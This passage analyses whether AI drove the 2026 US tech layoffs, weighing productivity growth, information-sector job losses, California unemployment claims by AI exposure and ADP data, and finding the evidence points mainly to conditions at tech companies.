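Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, proposed using growth in output per worker to test whether AI is replacing workers, because this measure doesn't depend on exposure scores or on what companies say. If AI does the work of employees who leave, the economy produces the same output with fewer people, so output per worker should grow faster. For example, if a company replaces 10 of its 100 workers with AI and its output stays the same, output per worker rises by 11%. Unless output per worker is growing faster across the economy, it is hard to argue that AI is replacing many workers.

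By late 2026 there were signs that output per worker was growing faster. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September, and employers had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month since January, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). The weak November report and its revisions to earlier months reduce that average to about 71,000. At either pace, the number of jobs grows only 0.5% to 0.7% a year. If third-quarter hiring was near the average, output per worker was growing by more than 3.5% a year, roughly twice its usual rate.

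That is a rough calculation from one quarter, and quarterly growth is erratic. It also doesn't show that AI was doing people's work, because investment in AI helped to drive the growth, and building a data centre adds to output before its computers are in use. Still, Oxford Economics' argument relied on there being no productivity surge, and that was much less clear by the end of 2026.

Any productivity gain from AI will probably arrive late. In December, Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI, although the share was above 60% among computing and publishing companies. A company that adopts AI first spends time choosing tools, training staff and changing its procedures, so output per worker can fall before it rises. By mid-2026, workers said AI was saving them 2.2% of their hours. Spread over the time since ChatGPT's launch, even that saving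 would add only about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is small enough to be hidden by the usual ups and downs.

National output per worker is far too coarse a measure to show whether AI caused the tech layoffs. Employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. If AI had taken over all that work with no loss of output, national output per worker would have risen by less than 0.1%. Even if those employees had each produced three times as much as the average worker, the rise would have been under 0.3%.

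Productivity figures for the tech industry alone would be more sensitive to any effect of AI. But as at Block, overstaffing before the layoffs would explain a rise in output per worker as well as AI would.

### Tech layoffs in industry and state data

Official statistics have no category for tech companies. The closest is the information sector, which includes software publishers and search engines but also film studios, broadcasters and telephone companies. It leaves out many IT consultancies.

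The Budget Lab found that layoffs in this sector had been rising since December 2025, but found no direct link to AI. Layoffs there rose by another 25,000 in October, while national layoffs stayed flat. The sector lost 23,000 jobs in August, nearly three times its average monthly loss of 8,000 over the previous year, according to Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026). The sector had fewer than 3 million employees, so at that average rate it was shrinking by about 3% a year while national employment grew.

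California's unemployment claims give more direct evidence about people who lost tech jobs. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, combined the claims with measures of each occupation's AI exposure. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, however, such claims rose sharply after ChatGPT's release and stayed high. They were also elevated in the information and professional services industries, and among college-educated workers throughout the state.

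This confirms that a statewide figure can look normal despite a serious local problem. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the claims began rising during the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, when AI tools could do little of the work. The 2026 cuts also did not produce a continuous rise in claims. By September, the three-month average of claims from occupations with high potential exposure to AI had fallen from about 52,200 to 49,900.

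A claim also can't show how AI led to the layoff. An engineer whom Oracle dismissed to save cash would look the same in the data as one whose work a coding agent had taken over. Exposure scores measure whether AI could do the work, so comparisons between occupations mainly test for substitution, and perhaps for anticipation. They are a poor test for cuts made to pay for data centres, because a company can make those cuts in any department.

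In ADP's records, experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI had not fallen behind by June 2026. If AI had replaced experienced programmers and other office staff in large numbers, these workers should have fallen behind in many industries, because a programmer at an insurance company can use the same coding agent as a programmer at Meta. This suggests that the tech layoffs depended heavily on conditions at tech companies, such as data-centre bills, anxious investors or surplus staff hired during the pandemic. However, tech companies also adopted AI earlier than most, so the same cuts may reach other industries later.

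California's unemployment claims could help separate these explanations because they can be sorted by both occupation and industry. If programmers' claims rose at tech companies but stayed flat at banks and hospitals that used the same coding agents, the cause would more likely be something specific to the tech companies. If claims also rose at the banks and hospitals soon after they adopted the agents, it would be much more plausible that AI was replacing programmers.
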